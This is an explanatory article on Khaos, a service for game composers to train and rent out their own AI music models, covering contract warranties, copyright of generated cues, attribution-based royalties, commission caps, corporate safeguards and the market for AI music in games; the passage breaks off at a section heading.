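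In a commissioning contract, the composer usually promises that the music is original, that she owns it or has permission for everything in it, and that it infringes nobody's rights. If the studio is buying exclusive rights, she also promises that she hasn't granted them to anyone else. If any of these promises is false, she often has to cover the studio's losses, which could be far more than her fee.

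According to Khaos, a finished track can carry these normal warranties. A composer can sign them, but she then takes the risk that the base model has supplied somebody else's melody. She might ask to limit her promise that the track doesn't infringe to what she knows, and to cap her liability at the fee. She should also tell the studio which parts AI generated, especially if the contract bans AI or the studio plans to register the music in the United States.

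### Three versions of a battle cue

Suppose a client types a description into the invented composer's model and gets a two-minute battle cue. If the studio uses it untouched, it should be easy to identify from the watermark and log, but the rights are weak. In Britain the composition may have 50 years of protection, with some doubt about who owns it, and PRS won't register it. In the United States it probably has no protection. Any recognisable passage from one of her old cues keeps its existing copyright. She can't honestly sell the cue as her own original composition, but she could license the recording and state how the model made it.

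If she rearranges the cue only by moving the quiet section to the start and removing the drums, PRS would probably call that editing. If she writes a new countermelody and changes the harmony throughout, she has a much better claim to authorship and can reasonably consider registering it. In an American registration, she would still have to disclose the generated material. The watermark may not survive her changes, so she should keep the original output and her drafts.

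Finally, suppose she writes a new three-minute score, borrows only a four-bar phrase from the output, and has a live cellist play it. The score as a whole is hers, and she can register it with PRS. Her warranties are nearly the normal ones, but she still needs to check that the phrase doesn't come from someone else's music or from a theme she has licensed exclusively to another studio. If a rival copied just those four bars, she might struggle to enforce her rights, at least in the United States. The new recording wouldn't carry the watermark, so Khaos would know she had used its model only if she reported it.

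## Who is paid, who owns the model and who controls the company

Khaos takes a commission of at most 10% of what clients and fans pay to use composers' models in the Listening Space, and the composers keep the rest. Boucher reports that the company has written this cap into its articles of association, the rules that govern how a British company is run. For a founding cohort of composers, the cap is permanently 5%. Khaos hasn't said who qualifies for the cohort, but the roughly 200 people on the early-access list seem the most likely members.

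Labels, publishers and production libraries can instead pay Khaos a fixed fee for a site under their own brand. The cap limits only what Khaos takes, so it wouldn't necessarily stop a library from keeping half of what its composers' models earn. For a composer who joins through a library, the library's contract is as important to read as Khaos's terms.

Khaos may need those fixed fees to stay in business, because its commission is low. To earn £100,000 a year from a 10% commission, it would need £1 million of sales in the Listening Space, or £5,000 for each of 200 composers. If all 200 belonged to the founding cohort, each model would have to bring in £10,000.

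### Where £100 goes

Suppose a studio pays £100 for a cue from the hypothetical composer's model. The table's figures apply if Khaos takes its maximum commission and its attribution method works as well on ordinary sales as in the company's own tests.

| | Ordinary terms | Founding cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Khaos's commission | £10 | £5 |
| Composer's side | £90 | £95 |
| Amount reaching the correct track | £78.30 to £81 | £82.65 to £85.50 |
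| Amount going elsewhere | £9 to £11.70 | £9.50 to £12.35 |

In the founding cohort, attribution errors would misdirect more money than Khaos would receive. They would make no difference to a composer who wrote and performed everything alone, because the money for every track would go to her. The invented composer has 15 tracks like that, and if she trained a model only on those, she would receive the full £90 however inaccurate the attribution was.

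Errors matter when the tracks have different writers or performers. Suppose the cue came entirely from a piece the composer wrote with her friend, and they split its income equally. Each should get £45. If the method assigns only £78.30 of the £90 to that piece and the other £11.70 to tracks the composer made alone, her friend gets £39.15 and she gets £50.85, which includes £5.85 that her friend should have received.

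Random errors tend to cancel out over many sales. Suppose each of her 25 tracks is the true source of one £100 sale, and each time the method spreads the missing £11.70 evenly over the other 24 tracks. Every track then gets the £90 it should have earned.

Errors that keep favouring the same track don't cancel out. If one track collected the missing £11.70 from all 24 other sales, it would receive about £359, four times what it should have earned. That is an extreme case, but Han and colleagues found that some tracks score high for almost every output, which would push payments towards those tracks.

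VAT and card fees may also reduce the £100 before it is divided. If a British client's price includes VAT, £16.67 goes to the tax authority, and 90% of the rest is £75. Card fees are a larger share of small payments. If a fan spends £1 and the card processor charges 20p, the composer's 90% could be 90p or 72p, depending on whether Khaos deducts the fee first. The company hasn't said what it counts as revenue.

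### Whether performers share the composer's 90%

Khaos promises that composers keep at least 90% and that the writers and performers behind the tracks get paid. If a cue draws on a track with a hired cellist, Khaos can keep both promises literally only by paying the cellist from its commission. More likely, she and the composer share that 90%. Khaos hasn't disclosed which arrangement it uses, or how writers and performers divide a track's money.

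Suppose the cellist has agreed to 20% of whatever her track earns, and the whole cue came from that track. She would get £18 of the £90, and the composer would keep £72. Khaos's £10 commission couldn't cover the £18. A composer should therefore expect at most 90% for herself and her collaborators combined, unless she is in the founding cohort. She should agree on the split with each collaborator before training.

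Boucher mentions no advance or minimum payment for anyone on the composer's side, so a cellist who gives permission might earn nothing if clients never use the model. Game composers usually ask to be paid upfront, and session players may prefer that too.

### When a royalty is better than a fixed fee

Royalties suit musicians best when attribution is accurate. Zhang and colleagues worked out how accurate it needs to be for a market in which one AI platform licenses whole catalogues from many musicians. Four of them had also worked on the 2023 paper in which Deng and colleagues argued for royalties because one-off licences don't provide recurring income.

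In their market, the platform pays each musician as follows:

$$w = f + \rho\,\hat{a}\,\pi$$

- $w$ is the total payment.
- $f$ is a fixed fee.
- $\rho$ is the royalty rate, from 0 to 1.
- $\hat{a}$ is the musician's measured attribution score.
- $\pi$ is the platform's revenue over the period.

The platform can only pay on the measured score, which differs from the musician's true contribution, $a^*$. The researchers call the link between the two *informativeness*:

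$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{a}, a^*)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{a})}$$

The covariance on top measures how closely the score and the true contribution rise and fall together, and the variance below measures how much the score varies. Their ratio is how much the true contribution rises, on average, when the score rises by one. If the scores are correct apart from random noise, informativeness lies between 0, where the scores contain no information about the true contribution, and 1, where the platform can treat them as the true contribution.

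Suppose the true contribution has a variance of 4 and the method adds noise with a variance of 12. The scores then have a variance of 16, and informativeness is 4/16, or 0.25. A score 8 points above average suggests a true contribution only 2 points above average.

The researchers then looked for a royalty rate that makes pay follow contribution without making it too unpredictable. Writing $v$ for $\hat{a}\pi$, the revenue attributed to the musician, they maximise:

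$$\rho\,\operatorname{Cov}(v, a^*\pi) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\rho^2\operatorname{Var}(v)$$

The first term is the benefit of pay that follows contribution. The second is the cost of unpredictable pay, and $\alpha$ is the musician's risk aversion, meaning how much she dislikes it. The benefit grows in line with the royalty rate but the cost grows with its square, so beyond some point a higher rate does more harm than good. That point is the benchmark rate:

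$$\rho^* = \frac{\mathcal{I}}{\alpha}, \quad \text{limited to the range 0 to 1}$$

With informativeness of 0.25 and risk aversion of 2, the rate is 12.5%. Perfect attribution would raise it to 50%. If the scores contain almost no information, the rate falls close to zero and the musician should get nearly all her money as a fixed fee.

The formula assumes that pay should follow contribution. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their basic model, a platform interested only in profit would offer no royalty. Musicians accept unpredictable pay only if the platform raises their fixed fee to compensate, so paying only a fixed fee is cheaper. The argument for royalties therefore depends partly on a view about fairness.

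### The test on 22 catalogues

To measure informativeness, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Audio Open on 475 tracks by 22 artists, then trained 22 more versions, each without one artist's catalogue. They generated 200 pieces with the full model and measured how much worse each of the other versions was at producing them. They treated this difference as the missing artist's true contribution and used it to check EKFAC and D-TRAK, two gradient-based methods that need less computation.

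| | EKFAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with retraining | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Average linear correlation with retraining | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Typical scale of scores relative to true contribution | 7,966 | 5.25 |
| Artists whose scores tended to move the wrong way | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Artists for whom the signal was stronger than the noise | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The two methods ranked artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of more than a thousand. A contract that paid a fixed amount per point would therefore pay very different sums depending on the method. Khaos would avoid much of this problem if it divided a fixed £90, because multiplying every score by the same number wouldn't change anybody's share. But it could still underpay a cellist whose scores fell when her true contribution rose.

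At a risk aversion of 2, none of the 22 artists had attribution precise enough for a royalty to do better than a fixed fee. When the researchers assumed less risk aversion, one artist qualified, a classical musician with 31 tracks, and only under D-TRAK. A pilot test with 100 artists and a model that generates notes gave a similar result. The researchers estimate that current methods deliver about 10% of the benefit of perfect attribution, and that reaching 50% would take a signal 25 to 40 times stronger relative to the noise.

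Khaos's 87p to 90p can't go into this formula because it measures how much money reached a known source in the company's tests, not informativeness. Informativeness depends on whether a musician's scores rise and fall with her true contribution across many outputs, including those with no single source. A method could do well in Khaos's tests and still have low informativeness.

The catalogue test is less discouraging for Khaos because a composer with only 25 tracks can measure a track's effect by retraining the model without it, instead of using an approximation that takes less computation. In the experiment, leaving out an artist made the model worse at producing a given piece in 97.6% of cases. Each of the 22 artists supplied about 4.5% of the tracks on average, which is close to the 4% that one track makes up in the invented composer's catalogue. Her tracks probably resemble each other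 more than those artists' did, so the effect of removing one could be harder to detect.

She could also use the researchers' idea of measuring whole catalogues instead of single tracks. If the same cellist played on four of her tracks for the same share of the income, Khaos could treat those four as a group. It would then need to retrain the model fewer times, and confusing one of the four with another would no longer affect anyone's pay.

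Zhang and colleagues also find that a musician who can alter her scores before reporting them benefits from making them look steadier than they are, and that no contract of the kind they study can prevent this. They recommend that someone else calculate or oversee the scores. Khaos faces a cruder version of this problem if attribution runs on the composer's computer, because the composer could earn more by moving credit from the cellist's tracks to her own solo tracks. Khaos could run the calculation itself, but it would need access to the model and the recordings. It could instead have the Workshop produce a tamper-resistant log that the cellist may inspect.

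A simpler solution is to pay the cellist a fixed fee when she gives permission, perhaps with a small royalty on top. Her pay would then depend less on the scores. The composer would take on more risk, because she would have to pay before knowing whether anyone would use the model.

### How Delphos, Aiode and STIM pay musicians

Delphos's Soundworlds are the closest equivalent to Khaos's composer-owned models. Delphos describes a Soundworld as a private model based only on the user's music, and promises that the user owns all its output. Wieduwilt (2026) adds in *77% of producers fear AI kills creativity* that owners earn money on each transaction and can withdraw access at any time. His blog sells promotion to makers of AI tools, so it isn't a strong source for how well this works in practice.

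Soundworlds generate notes, which Delphos's software can turn into audio. The tool for building one comes with a $500-a-month subscription, according to Wieduwilt. A composer would have to earn $6,000 a year from her Soundworld to cover the subscription, whereas the Khaos Workshop is free. A free tool makes more sense for composers who don't know whether clients will want their model.

Aiode, a music studio run by AI software, builds models of individual session musicians. The musicians record performances for training and help direct how the model represents their playing. Producers can then add a virtual version of a musician to a track. Kamienski's *From Beta to Boom*, an article made in partnership with Aiode, reports that the musician gets paid whenever a producer uses the virtual version, but gives no percentage.

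This arrangement needs very little attribution, because the producer's choice of musician determines who gets paid. The same is true for most of Khaos's income. When a client picks the invented composer's model, that choice makes her the main recipient, and Khaos needs attribution only to divide the income between her and her collaborators. A service that trained one model on the work of thousands of composers would have to estimate each composer's share.

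But Aiode's musicians don't own the models. BandLab Technologies (2026), which bought the company in July, called them Aiode's "proprietary models". BandLab said existing agreements with musicians would stay in place and the founders would keep running the business. Winter Music Conference's *BandLab Acquires Aiode as AI Music Licensing Faces Closer Scrutiny* (2026) pointed out that the announcement didn't specify the royalty terms or what happens when an artist wants to leave.

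The Swedish collecting society STIM instead licenses its members' compositions to AI companies for training, so members earn money from models that other people own. Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that helps fans and creators make covers and AI-generated songs, was the first company to use the licence, according to CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*. A STIM manager told Euronews (2025) that companies pay a mixture of licence fees and revenue shares, and that musicians also receive an upfront payment for training.

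STIM divides the training money equally among all the works in the licence. If a company paid £10,000 to train on 100,000 works, each would earn 10p. Money from generated music goes to the works that attribution identifies as influences. Where attribution isn't reliable, STIM bases payment on how the works were used in the training data. The society calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method" and initially asks companies for monthly analyses so it can evaluate the technology.

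STIM's fallback would be useful at Khaos too. If the method couldn't identify which of the composer's tracks had shaped a cue, Khaos could divide the money among them equally or by length. The cellist would get a small but predictable amount whenever a client used the model. Khaos hasn't said what it does with money it can't confidently assign.

Warner Music Group bought Sureel, STIM's preferred attribution provider, in June 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*. Warner also owns a large music publisher, so it now controls a tool that helps determine whether its own songs or other companies' songs earn money. This makes independent checks more important, though it doesn't mean Sureel will favour Warner. Khaos has a milder conflict of interest, because it measures influence itself but takes the same commission whichever track gets the credit.

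### What it means to own a model

Companies use the word "ownership" for different things. Soundverse, another AI music service, offers a licence called Full Ownership that gives customers exclusive ownership of the recording they export, but not of the model that made it. Khaos goes further and promises that composers own the model "outright". In practice, that ownership depends on what composers can do with the weights and whether they can stop others from using them.

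English law has traditionally not treated information as property in the way it treats physical objects. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that some digital things can be property, but the Law Commission, which drafted it, mainly had in mind assets such as crypto-tokens, which only one person can control at a time. Anyone can copy a model's weights file without taking the original away, so the file probably doesn't qualify.

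Copyright in the model's weights is also uncertain. The composer may own the copyright in her music, but that doesn't automatically give her copyright in the numbers a program calculates from it. Copyright would protect the weights only if they reflected her own creative choices. She chooses the tracks and perhaps a few training settings, while the software sets millions of weights.

She could fall back on Britain's rule for computer-generated works and argue that she made the arrangements necessary to create the weights. Khaos could make a similar argument, since it designed the training program. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the rule is untested even for the output of modern generative AI, and the government has proposed removing it.

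Trade secret law is probably her best protection. It covers information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and belongs to someone who takes reasonable steps to protect it. A model that stays on her password-protected computer should meet that test. If someone stole the file, she could sue them and anyone else who used it knowing where it came from. Once the weights had spread across the internet, though, they would no longer be secret. Trade secret law also wouldn't stop a rival from training a similar model on her released recordings. To prevent that, she would have to rely on copyright in the music.

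The Listening Space makes it harder for a composer to keep her model's weights secret. Clients need to use the model when her computer is switched off, which suggests that Khaos hosts a copy, but the company hasn't said where these models run. If Khaos does host them, its contract with the composer should require it to keep the weights confidential, use them only for her clients and delete them when she leaves.

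### Whether she can sell it

Boucher also reports a ban on reselling models, licensing them to AI companies or using them to train other models. If the ban applies to Khaos, it would protect composers from the company and any future owner of the company. If it also applies to the composers, they don't own their models in the usual sense, because an owner can normally sell what she owns.

The difference would matter to a retiring composer who wanted to sell her model to a publisher along with her catalogue, and it might matter to her heirs. A ban on using one model to train another could even stop her from building a new version from the old one, although Khaos presumably doesn't intend that.

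A reasonable argument for barring composers from selling their models is that the cellist may have agreed to a model that her friend controls, not one that a large AI company can buy. But a ban wouldn't fully protect her, because the composer could still license the recordings, subject to her rights. An AI company would probably prefer the recordings, since it could add them to its own training data. The cellist's consent form should cover both the sale of the model and the licensing of the recordings.

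Clients need a restriction too, because one could pay for thousands of cues in the Listening Space and train a new model on them without seeing the weights. A ban that applied only to Khaos and its composers would not prevent this. Khaos could forbid it in its terms and watch for unusually heavy use.

### What survives if Khaos closes

A composer who has the weights on her own computer could keep using them after Khaos closed, as long as the software didn't need to contact the company's servers. If the weights are an add-on to a base model, she would also need that model and a licence to run it. An open file format and permission to use other software would protect her ownership much better than a promise that Khaos will stay in business.

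She would lose the Listening Space and its clients. She might also lose access to the usage records and the software that reads the watermarks, which could make it hard to prove years later that her model had produced a particular cue. She should download each record when she makes a sale. Khaos could help by depositing a copy of the watermark software with an independent organisation, which would release it if the company closed.

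Any money that Khaos had collected but not yet paid out would also be at risk. In a British insolvency, composers would normally be unsecured creditors, who are paid after banks with security over the company's assets and often recover little. Khaos could protect composers' income by holding it on trust in a separate account. To a composer waiting for a year's income, this protection would matter more than whether the commission was 5% or 10%.

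An administrator, the insolvency specialist who takes over a failing company, can sell its software and brand without the shareholders' approval. The administrator can't sell models that belong to composers, but unclear terms could lead to a dispute about the copies on Khaos's servers.

### Who can change the 10% cap

Putting the cap in the articles makes it harder to change than a price on a website. Under the Companies Act 2006, changing a company's articles normally takes a special resolution, which needs at least 75% of the shareholders' votes. This safeguard is weak if one person holds most of the shares. Green has funded Khaos with his own money, so he may have enough votes to change the articles alone, although Boucher doesn't report who owns the company.

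A company can entrench part of its articles, which makes that part harder to change. For example, a change might require 90% of the votes or the consent of a particular shareholder. An entrenched rule can still be changed if every shareholder agrees or a court orders it. Khaos hasn't said whether it has entrenched the cap.

Composers also can't normally enforce a company's articles, which are a contract between the company and its shareholders. British law lets outsiders enforce some contracts made for their benefit, but it excludes articles. If Khaos started charging 15%, a composer who held no shares couldn't sue just because the articles said 10%. She would need the cap in her own contract with Khaos, and a term that stops the company from changing it without her agreement.

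The same is true of the founding cohort's 5%. A permanent rate is worth much more if each member has a signed contract that also binds any company taking over the Listening Space. Companies House publishes the articles of every British company, so composers can check the wording before they join.

### What the foundation can block

Khaos has given a non-profit foundation a guardian share, a special share with a veto over any sale of the company. Other shareholders normally can't remove a right attached to one class of shares without the consent of that class. If the foundation holds the only guardian share, Green and any future investors would need its agreement to remove the veto, unless the articles provide another way.

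The veto should stop Green from selling all his shares to a large AI company against the foundation's wishes. Whether it covers anything else depends on its wording. Khaos could sell its software and customer contracts without changing owners. It could also give another business an exclusive licence to its technology, or issue so many new shares that an investor gained control. A well-drafted veto would cover all of these, and changes to the commission cap.

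The foundation can't make Khaos profitable or keep it open, and it probably couldn't stop an administrator from selling the business if Khaos failed. The foundation also needs to be independent, because if Green appointed all its trustees and could replace them, he could in effect approve a sale himself. Boucher doesn't name the foundation or its trustees.

Reuters is a useful precedent. When the news agency floated on the stock market in 1984, it gave a single Founders Share to a separate company whose trustees had to protect Reuters' independence. The trustees could outvote all other shareholders if anyone tried to take control, and Reuters' articles of association barred any shareholder from owning 15% or more.

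In 2007 the Canadian publisher Thomson offered to buy Reuters. The trustees supported the deal, and their power gave them a say in its terms. They waived the limit for the Thomson family's holding company, which ended up with about 53% of the merged business. In return, Thomson agreed to apply Reuters's principles of independence to the whole group, and the trustees received a new Founders Share in it.

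## What the tool offers composers competing with AI music

A composer who owns her model and keeps most of its income still needs paying customers. Boucher reports that Green's solution is to offer a cheaper tier of music in her own sound, for the fast, low-budget work he believes composers are losing to generic AI music.

This assumes that the work is disappearing because of AI, that clients who could use a generic tool would pay more for a particular composer, and that the cheap sales wouldn't replace jobs she would have done at her full rate.

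### How much work composers have lost

CNA's *Singapore music studios feel the squeeze as clients turn to AI-generated content* reported in June 2026 that project budgets at some firms had shrunk by up to 60% as AI became more common in music and voiceovers. The 60% figure is the worst case and comes from the firms themselves.

Game audio looked healthier the year before. Mix's *Game Audio 2025* (2025) reported higher pay in the annual survey by GameSoundCon, a conference on game music and sound. But the survey is a poor guide to what freelance composers earn from small games. Its 654 respondents included sound designers and programmers, and most were working professionals. People who have left the business rarely answer such surveys.

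According to Sound On Sound (2025), the same survey found that outsourcing has grown since the first one in 2014, and that more people now make a career as employees of audio outsourcing companies. Their employers usually own what they write, so these employees would have little music of their own to train a Khaos model on.

Job counts are the closest thing to a measure of lost work, but they cover much more than music. *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) reports that the United States has lost over 200,000 creative-industry jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Politano finds similar losses only around the 2001 and 2008 recessions, but says AI's share is extremely difficult to prove. Media companies have reasons to hide their use of AI, including fear of weakening their copyrights. Job counts can also miss freelancers who get fewer commissions but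 don't lose a job.

Survey data is better for British illustrators than for composers. *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (新京报, 2026) reports that 46% of the 549 illustrators who answered a 2026 Association of Illustrators survey had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. Of those who could estimate their losses, over half had lost at least £2,500 in a year and almost a quarter £10,000 or more. The association also blamed a weak economy and years of tight creative budgets.

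Clients had asked 36% of the illustrators to trace, alter or redraw AI-generated images. Music may not follow illustration, but this should worry composers, because clients could similarly ask them to fix Suno tracks. A composer's own model is little use for that job, because the client has already chosen a different sound.

Forecasts are even weaker evidence. In December 2024, CISAC published a study projecting that generative AI would put 24% of music creators' income at risk by 2028. The projection covers all kinds of music, and CISAC has a stake in the issue because its member societies want AI companies to pay for training. Green's premise is plausible, but none of these figures measures how much work game composers have lost to AI.

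### Green's three examples

Green's examples (a longer cue, a sparser one and one without the piano) all start from music the composer has already written, so the client has already found her and probably paid her. The work most exposed to AI is for clients who never contact a composer, such as a small developer who types a prompt to get a menu theme.

Two of the examples barely need AI. If the composer still has her project file, she can mute the piano and export a new version in minutes. A sparser version might take a little longer because she has to rebalance the remaining parts. Composers for production libraries, which license ready-made music, routinely deliver alternative mixes like these alongside the main track.

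The longer cue is a better use of the technology. Writing 90 good seconds could take her several hours, while a model trained to fill gaps can suggest a dozen continuations in a few minutes.

A client could also generate the extra music without waiting for the composer. A developer who finds out on Sunday night that a boss fight lasts longer than its music may value that more than a discount. But unfinished output has weaker legal protection, and the developer would have to wait for the composer to finish it.

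A composer could also use her Khaos Workshop model privately, without giving clients access to it. Ilya Tolchenov of Delphos told Music Business Worldwide that a musician could train one of his company's generators and use it to write faster. If a composer could do the same with her Khaos model and write a small game's score in four days instead of ten, she might be able to accept a fee she would otherwise have to refuse. This is the most convincing version of the cheaper tier, because she still chooses every note that reaches the client. However, Khaos would earn no commission from the Listening Space on this work.

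### When cheap sales replace full-price work

The obvious risk is that her existing clients switch to the cheap tier. How much switching she can afford depends on her prices and on how long each cue takes her:

$$s^* = \frac{0.9p - wh}{P - wH}$$

- $s^*$ is the share of cheap sales that can replace full-price commissions before she ends up worse off.
- $p$ is the cheap price, and 0.9 allows for Khaos's maximum commission.
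- $P$ is her full price.
- $h$ and $H$ are the hours she spends on a cheap cue and a full-price cue.
- $w$ is what an hour of her time is worth to her.

Suppose a composer charges £600 for a cue that takes her 12 hours, and £150 for a generated cue that she finishes in two. She values her time at £25 an hour. The full-price cue leaves her £300 after her time, and the cheaper one leaves £85. She breaks even if about 28% of her cheaper sales replace full-price ones. Above that, she earns less than she would without the cheaper tier, even if it sells well.

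The result depends heavily on how long the composer takes to finish the generated cue. If it needs five hours of repairs, it leaves her only £10, and the break-even share falls to about 3%, so one lost commission in every 30 cheap sales would cancel the gain. A composer should time herself on a few real briefs before she sets a price.

The usual reply is that she would have lost these jobs anyway, so £150 is better than nothing. That's a good argument when the developer was about to use a generic tool, but a bad one when he asked for a longer version of her cue, since he has few other places to get it. Green's own examples are mostly of the second kind.

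She can reduce the risk by making the two products different. The cheap tier could be non-exclusive, or only for games with budgets below a certain amount, much as Stability AI's free licence is only for smaller businesses. Khaos hasn't said whether composers can set limits based on a client's budget.

Even selling separate products might not protect her rates for long. A client who has paid £150 for two minutes of her music may not want to pay £600 the next time, whatever the contract says about exclusivity. In the illustrators' survey, 31% had come under pressure to lower their fees.

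### Competing with cheaper tools

She can't beat Suno on price. In 2025 its basic paid plan cost $10 a month and covered about 500 songs, so £150 would have bought more than a year of it. A developer who only needs pleasant menu music has little reason to pay her.

A composer has a better chance when new music has to match a game's existing music. If a developer has licensed 20 minutes of music from her and needs two more, a generic tool's music may fit the genre but sound like it belongs to a different game. This advantage again depends on clients she already has. A developer may also pay for somebody to take responsibility for the result, or for a record of where the music came from.

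Composers face cheap competition from services that adapt existing music, as well as from generators. In *Tyger and UMG bring adaptive human-made music to video games*, Girdwood (2026) reported in October that Universal had licensed its catalogue to Tyger, which uses AI to select and adapt music for games. A developer who dislikes generated music but can't afford a bespoke score could choose a service like Tyger instead of a Khaos model.

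### Whether game developers want AI music

Game developers have become much more hostile to generative AI. In surveys by the conference organizer GDC, the share who thought it was bad for the industry rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in January 2026 (GDC, 2026). By November 2026 it had reached 55%, while 35% thought the effects were mixed and 8% thought they were good, according to IT之家's *GDC调查：40%游戏产业从业者在使用AI，55%对其持批评态度* (2026).

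The November survey covered more than 2,600 people in 69 countries. *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that the organisers wanted a more global sample because developers in Asia hold different views from those in North America and Europe. In the January survey, 54% of respondents were based in the United States, according to the *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026). A small change between the surveys could therefore reflect who answered, but the jump from 18% to more than half is too large to explain that way.

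Even so, Lane (2026) reports in *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report* that 40% of developers used AI at work in November, a slight uptick. Most of this use has little to do with music. Of those developers, 73% used it for research or brainstorming and 56% for writing or checking code, but only 22% used it to make concept art or work out visual ideas.

Higher figures for studios are consistent with this, because a studio counts as a user if a few of its programmers use a chatbot. According to VGC's *Report finds that 94% of studios use AI* (2026), a research firm interviewed 101 senior studio leaders and found that 94% of studios use AI, but more than half said it wasn't deeply embedded in production.

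Mobile studios may be Khaos's most likely customers. In the November survey, 70% of people at studios that make only mobile games used generative AI, as did 58% of those working on free-to-play games. These games often add new events and levels for years after release, so they need a steady supply of music that matches their existing music.

Independent developers fit Green's description of thin budgets, but they may be harder to persuade. GamesRadar+'s *It creates lesser games* describes 25 independent developers who avoid generative AI. The article was written to explain why such developers avoid it, so it can't show how common they are. *GDC 調查：四成遊戲開發者已導入生成式 AI* (林, 2026) reports that 9% of developers at independent studios felt encouraged or pressed to use AI, compared with 27% at the largest studios. But the largest studios often have composers on staff.

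Studios also have to consider how players will react. In June 2026 the developer of *1666 Amsterdam* apologised for AI material in a demo and promised that the full game would contain none (Gerblick, 2026, *1666 Amsterdam dev apologizes for AI in prologue demo*). A developer that used a Khaos model could truthfully say that the composer had agreed and been paid. Some players would accept that, but others object to generated music no matter who trained the model, and the studio may have to disclose its use because some stores require it.

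IT之家 lists the developers' main worries as copyright, the replacement of people and the loss of professional skills. Khaos's consent and records address copyright, at least for the composer's own music. They do much less about replacement, since a client who generates a string part from a Khaos model still doesn't hire a string player.

### Composers who reject AI and composers who use it

Petri Alanko, who wrote the music for *Control Resonant*, doesn't want studios to use AI or library music. In *Please, no library or AI music. Love your game, love your handiwork* (Williams and Dwiar, 2026), he presents this as respect for the game and its players. He has worked with the game's developer, Remedy, since 2004. A composer with a relationship like that has little need to offer a cheaper tier, and doing so could damage his reputation.

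Cody Matthew Johnson, who scored *Echoes of Central Park*, an expansion for *The Division 2*, is more open to the technology. He thinks AI's greatest creative value is as "an assistive technology" that makes music-making more accessible, and that its role should end there (Williams and Dwiar, 2026, *The Division 2 Echoes of Central Park composer shares his stance*). He sees both recordings and compositions as products of human connection. By that standard, a composer could probably use her own model to sketch ideas, but it would be much harder to justify letting strangers generate finished cues from it.

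Many musicians already use AI in some form. ArtistDirect's *AI Music Adoption Among Musicians* (2026) compiles surveys by collecting societies, in which 38% of 4,274 respondents in Australia and New Zealand, 47% of 1,108 in Finland and 34% of 1,257 in Spain had used it. Surveys by the music software companies LANDR and Moises found higher rates, 87% and 67%, but drew largely on people who already used such products.

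These surveys count everything from removing noise to generating whole songs as AI use. A composer who isolates vocals with AI but would never generate a melody with it still counts as an AI user, so the figures can't show how many composers would want to train a model or rent it out. Khaos's early-access list of 200 people can't show this either, because those people asked to join.

### Whether the lawsuits are being won

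The results so far are more mixed than Green's "they are being won" suggests.

His best support comes from Germany, where a Munich court ruled in November 2025 for the collecting society GEMA against OpenAI. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, and that storing and reproducing them required a licence. That case concerned lyrics reproduced by a chatbot, not generated audio. GEMA's case against Suno, filed in January 2025, is closer to composers' concerns because it alleges that Suno's output closely resembles songs by GEMA's members.

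In Britain, by contrast, the main ruling largely favoured the AI company. Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator but, during the trial, dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected Getty's argument that the model was an infringing copy, because the model didn't store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow point about trademarks, though the judge let it appeal on infringing copies. If the ruling stands, a British composer will struggle to sue at home over a model trained abroad.

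American courts have disagreed about whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. Thomson Reuters won its case about legal texts, but in June 2025 a California judge held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, while its collection of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book.

Days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta against a group of authors because they hadn't produced enough evidence that its model harmed the market for their books. He suggested that authors with better evidence of AI work flooding their market could often win. Good data on composers' lost income could therefore matter in court as well as to Khaos.

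By the end of 2025, the largest American music cases had led to settlements but no judgments. Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and its rival Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the next month. Independent musicians have also sued, including the country singer Tony Justice, who filed class actions in June 2025.

An individual composer might not benefit from a legal victory. Anthropic's settlement covered only books whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. British copyright requires no registration, so many British composers have never registered their work in the US. If a music case ended in a similar settlement, those composers could get nothing.

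### What licensing deals offer one composer

The deals behind Suno v6 and Klay are with companies that control large catalogues. A composer whose publisher or label has signed one of these deals may receive a share, but the amount depends on her contract with that company, which may first deduct any advance she still owes. If a studio owns her score, the licence money belongs to the studio.

When Warner settled with Suno, it said its artists and songwriters could choose whether their names, voices and compositions appear in new AI music. That gives them some control over their work but doesn't set a price for it. Of Suno's v6 partners, Believe may be the most relevant to composers without a label, because it owns TuneCore, a service that puts musicians' own releases on streaming platforms. Even then, a composer would earn nothing from unreleased music, including cues from small games, which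 may be the ones she owns most clearly.

The payments could also be tiny. If a licence paid 10p for each work, as in the earlier example based on the Swedish society STIM, the invented composer would get £2.50 for training on all 25 of her tracks, far less than she would from a single £100 sale in the Listening Space. The licence's big advantage is that she doesn't have to find a client. She could do both if neither contract is exclusive and everyone with rights in the tracks agrees.

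Studios have a legal reason to prefer a composer's own model over generic tools trained on unlicensed music. That reason weakens as more generic tools license their training music, so Khaos has to rely more on each composer's sound and on whether studios care how much musicians get paid.

### Little-known composers

Clients will pay for a composer's model only if they want that particular composer's sound, which favours composers with a following. But well-known composers may not own the scores that clients want, and few clients may have heard of a beginner who has kept all her rights.

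Even an established composer would find it hard to sell enough cues. To reach the £5,000 of yearly sales in the earlier example of Khaos's commission, she would have to sell 34 cues a year at £150 each. A composer who finishes three small games a year might not know that many potential buyers.

Khaos could help by letting clients search by sound instead of by name. A developer could describe a scene, hear short examples from several models and choose one. This would give beginners a chance, but it would also let clients compare composers directly, which would encourage composers to undercut each other. A production library with its own Khaos site might do better, because it already has clients and people who can recommend a composer.

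### What early-access data could show

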